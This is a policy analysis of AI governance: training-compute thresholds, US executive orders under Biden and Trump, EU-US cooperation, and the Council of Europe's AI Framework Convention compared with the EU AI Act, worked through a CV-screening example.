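The threshold of 10^26 operations, which in 2023 looked like a way to catch the next generation of models, would have missed many of them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of these models could still be above the EU's threshold, though Kaplan gives no lower limit on the computation they used.

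backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for bigger models, and that much depends on how many operations the dangerous capabilities require.

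More and more AI models are crossing the fixed thresholds that regulators set for training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less computing, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers computing power an insufficient indicator of capability for this reason. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also exempt models with greater capabilities.

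*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for notification and closer evaluation. Biden's reporting requirement fits that description. The AI Act attaches heavier duties to its threshold, but a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. If the Commission uses it, this flexibility makes the EU's rule better than Biden's when algorithms are improving quickly.

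### The Trade and Technology Council

The note ends with EU-US work in the Trade and Technology Council. The two sides were carrying out a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. Their experts had listed 65 key terms, with EU and US interpretations and some shared definitions, and had compared each side's involvement in technical standards work. They were also compiling a catalogue of risks, including those of generative AI. In January 2023 the EU and the US had signed a separate arrangement on joint research, "AI for the Public Good".

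Szczepański lists all this without judging how much it mattered. Shared terms help in writing standards, which the AI Act depends on. But a glossary imposes no duties, and the two sides still had very different laws. Their ministers met in April 2024 and did not meet again in this format before Biden left office.

In September 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

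### After the revocation

Trump signed a replacement for Biden's AI order three days after revoking it. His administration's July 2025 action plan has three parts: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's AI website, lists three orders signed on 23 July 2025. They promote exports of American AI, speed up permits for data centres and aim to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. Trump told agencies to avoid buying models with what the administration regards as ideological bias, whereas Biden had told them to look for discrimination by algorithms.

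In December 2025, Trump issued an order seeking a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend some state laws.

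The order of 2 June 2026 came closer to Biden's order. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's (2026) *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, decide which models count. They use classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

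Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do because algorithms also matter, and testing the model directly avoids this problem. But a developer cannot know in advance how a model will score on a secret test, although it can estimate the number of training operations before training starts. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, a much narrower range of risks than the AI Act covers.

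The word "drastically" in Cameron's headline describes the order's subject better than its legal force. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any licence or permit for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory.

The administration kept to voluntary measures in September 2026, when the heads of large AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and reported that companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. *White House unveils ‘super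 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Which forecasts held

The forecast about Congress has been the most accurate. The Congressional Research Service found no broad federal AI law in June 2025, and a year later the national framework was still a draft.

The patchwork CSIS forecast also emerged, but much of it came from the states. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, Pillsbury reports. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, placed duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, so something like the EU's risk classes did reach the US, though through a state rather than the federal government. The note contains evidence that could have supported this forecast, reporting that 14 states passed AI laws between 2016 and 2022, led by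 Maryland with seven and California with six, but it doesn't discuss what the states might do next.

The warning about implementation proved right, though probably not in the way Szczepański intended. Critics had worried about the timetable, but the Biden White House reported in July 2024 that agencies had completed every task due in the first 270 days on time. The administration was assessing itself, and publishing guidance on schedule is easier than changing how companies behave. The Commerce Department made less progress on the reporting duty. It proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

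Brookings' view that the order signalled a US stance to the rest of the world has held up least well. The US declined to sign the Paris summit statement just over three weeks after revoking the order.

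## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. EPRS has written very little about it beyond the clause in Madiega's briefing and a general remark by Niestadt and Reichert that EU negotiators seek compatibility with EU law.

The obvious occasion for a fuller paper was the European Parliament's vote on 11 March 2026 on whether the EU should join the treaty. *European Parliament Plenary Session* (Ferguson, 2026) previewed that week's business for EPRS, and *Plenary round-up* (Sochacka, 2026) summarised it afterwards. Both cover a non-binding report on copyright and generative AI that MEPs had drawn up on their own initiative, but neither mentions the treaty, which the EU could not have joined without the Parliament's vote.

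These summaries cover only selected highlights, as EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for the later March session states, and EPRS may have covered the treaty elsewhere. Still, an MEP who used Ferguson's preview to prepare for the week would have had to learn of this vote from the agenda instead.

### Five years of talks

The Council of Europe is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. In 2019 its governments set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), describes the committee's 2020 study, which compared two forms of treaty. An ordinary convention would have given people specific rights, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves governments considerable choice in how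 to apply them. The committee thought a framework convention would avoid detailed rules that might be premature, attract more states, and be less likely to obstruct innovation.

Governments chose the framework convention, and a new committee negotiated it from 2022 to March 2024. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and ten countries outside Europe, which the Council of Europe lists as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and the US. China, India and Russia did not take part. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Civil society, universities and industry sent 68 representatives, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

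According to Hoxtell's (2025) report for the Global Public Policy Institute, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the talks did not begin in earnest until spring 2023. EU lawmakers were still working on the AI Act, and Commission officials slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022. Hoxtell relies heavily on interviews for this history because the Council of Europe does not publish governments' negotiating positions, as its secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in 2025.

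The first published draft, from June 2022, covered both public bodies and companies, gave people affected by AI a right to human review, and sorted risks into levels, with bans for the worst. The negotiators had dropped the risk levels by January 2023, and the right to human review and the direct coverage of companies by July 2023. The Council of Europe's governments adopted the final text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

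### What the treaty requires

Each party must make sure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not create new human rights. Its official explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes, describes the aim as helping parties apply their existing obligations to AI.

The treaty has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. Most are very general. On discrimination and privacy, the text largely refers parties back to laws they already have. Parties must take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, but they do not have to ensure it.

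The provisions on remedies are more concrete. If an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain to a competent authority and to get enough information to challenge a decision based substantially on the system. People should also be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

Governments must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and these must continue for as long as the system is in use. They include keeping records and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use. A government must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium, but it does not have to ban anything. The Council of Europe has published a voluntary method for these assessments, called HUDERIA. Hoxtell reports that about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025.

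### Companies, security and research

The full obligations apply to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that decides benefit claims for a ministry. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the explanatory report, new legislation is not always necessary, and voluntary measures can be enough. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and the Commission drafted a declaration to the same effect for the EU.

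Negotiators fought hard over whether the treaty should cover companies by default. According to Hoxtell, the EU wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out, while the US, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. Without a law from Congress, the Biden administration could not promise to regulate private companies. The EU gave way because the US might otherwise have left the talks, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI*. In return, the Commission secured the compulsory declaration, so each government must at least declare its choice.

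Under Article 3, each party "shall address" the risks from private companies, so Hoxtell goes a little too far in describing most private-sector activity as exempt. Stoyanova is right that this duty binds every party, even though the measures can vary. A government that did nothing would breach the treaty, but publishing a voluntary code would probably be enough to comply.

The US wanted wider coverage of national security than EU member states did. American officials argued that this would make it harder for governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, to join, and that governments with better records should not use security as an excuse. EU member states insisted that security was a national matter and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. The final text excludes activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they still comply with international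 human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

The treaty excludes national defence entirely because the Council of Europe's statute does not cover it. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The treaty next to the AI Act

Both texts are legally binding. The treaty is binding under international law on the EU and the states that ratify it, while the AI Act applies directly to companies and public bodies.

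In the EU, the treaty adds almost nothing to what companies must already do. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the EU would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as the rules on data protection and discrimination. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) describes the treaty as an international baseline and EU law as providing higher and more detailed protection.

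Part of that plan has been delayed. Two weeks after MEPs approved the treaty, they were due to vote on their position on delaying some of the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *Newsletter 25-26 March 2026 Brussels plenary session* (2026). The Digital Omnibus has since postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the EU has to rely more on its older laws to carry out the treaty.

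The treaty can reach further geographically than the AI Act. If Japan ratifies the treaty, for example, the Japanese government will have duties concerning AI that has no link to the EU.

Unlike the AI Act, the treaty has no risk tiers or list of high-risk uses. It requires measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and likely the harm is. Stoyanova argues that this does not necessarily make the treaty weaker, because the AI Act's categories have ambiguous exceptions. In asylum cases, for instance, people can disagree about whether a system performs only a "narrow procedural task".

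The criticism of the AI Act is fair, but it barely strengthens the case for the treaty. An unclear exception in the Act makes some cases uncertain but leaves the rest covered, whereas the treaty lets each government decide for itself what nearly every case requires.

The treaty is weakest on enforcement. Each party must have at least one independent and impartial body or procedure to oversee compliance, with the powers and resources to do so. The June 2022 draft went further by providing for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could have led to bans on particular systems.

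A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments and the EU, handles the international follow-up. Each party must send it a report within two years of joining, and at regular intervals after that. The Conference can make recommendations and consider amendments, but it cannot fine anyone. The parties must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The EU wants those rules to give it 27 votes, one for each of its members. If they don't, the Commission plans to propose that the member states join the treaty alongside the EU.

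Courts may matter more than the Conference. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, as Stoyanova notes, so the AI treaty could influence judgments against governments. That would take years and depend on someone bringing a suitable case.

### A CV-screening tool under both

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applicants from their CVs and rejects the lowest third before anyone in the personnel office looks at them. A 58-year-old applicant is rejected and suspects that the software marked her down for her age.

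The table compares her position in the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, with her position in a country that has ratified the treaty but chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies. Suppose this country's labour ministry has published a guide that advises employers to test such software for bias.

| | AI Act, from December 2027 | Treaty, with "other appropriate measures" |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The software's provider and the supermarket | The government |
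| Is the tool high-risk? | Yes, because recruitment is a listed use | The treaty has no such category |
| Before the tool is used | The provider must test it, control the quality of the training data and pass a conformity assessment | The guide recommends testing |
| What the applicant can find out | The supermarket must tell her about the tool and, if she asks, explain its part in the decision | The treaty guarantees her nothing |
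| Penalty for the companies | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None under the treaty |

The supermarket could not rely on the AI Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks, because scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling, which the exception does not cover. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU has to rely on age discrimination law and data protection law. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions but has many exceptions.

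In the other country, the supermarket can ignore the guide without breaking the treaty, since the treaty places no duties on it. The explanatory report names staff recruitment as an area where some people are in a weak position, so the government should consider recruitment. But the applicant's legal position against the supermarket is the same as before her country ratified the treaty.

If she had instead applied to the tax office, or to a recruitment agency working for it, the treaty's full obligations would apply, even if the software and the harm to her were the same. If the rejection significantly affected her human rights, she should then be able to get enough information to challenge it.

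### The critics, and the case for looser terms

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, welcomed the plan for a binding treaty in 2022. But by the last round of talks in March 2024 it was disappointed with the draft, largely because the provisions were so general. Civil society groups objected most to the latitude over private companies, arguing that the greatest risks come from how companies design and use AI. The two MEPs who steered the treaty through the Parliament supported it but pointed out that it does not explicitly require human oversight.

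The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had called for a treaty addressed to all stakeholders, with mechanisms to ensure that governments carried it out. PACE nevertheless "warmly" welcomed the finished draft.

Supporters reply that a stricter treaty would have had few members. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain, several other EU countries and the Commission preferred wide participation to a more ambitious text. They had little to lose from a weaker treaty, because the AI Act would apply in the EU whatever the treaty contained.

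By September 2025 the treaty had 17 signatories: the EU, eleven European countries outside it, Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the US. Signatories must still ratify the treaty to become parties, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the US will do so under President Trump. The EU may therefore have given way on companies without securing the member it most wanted. The concession would still be worthwhile if it brings in Canada, Japan and the UK, which had also asked for it.

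Hoxtell also compares the treaty with the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which is not tied to particular technologies and is still in use after more than twenty years. The comparison is limited because the AI treaty has fewer definite provisions. The Budapest Convention requires governments to criminalize specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system, so it is easy to check whether a country has complied.

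The bargain was sensible for the EU, which gave up nothing at home. People in countries with no AI law of their own lost the most from it, although some of those countries might not have signed a stricter treaty.

### Ratification and entry into force

The Parliament could approve or reject the treaty but not amend it. Its two lead committees backed it in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

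Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU's 27 members would not join separately, so the three would have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, such as Norway, Ukraine or the UK.

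Stoyanova found in 2025 that no state had ratified the treaty. Even if the EU's ratification had been the last of the five required, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 September 2026. As of December 2026, the EU is the only confirmed party, and it is unclear whether enough others have ratified the treaty for it to be in force.
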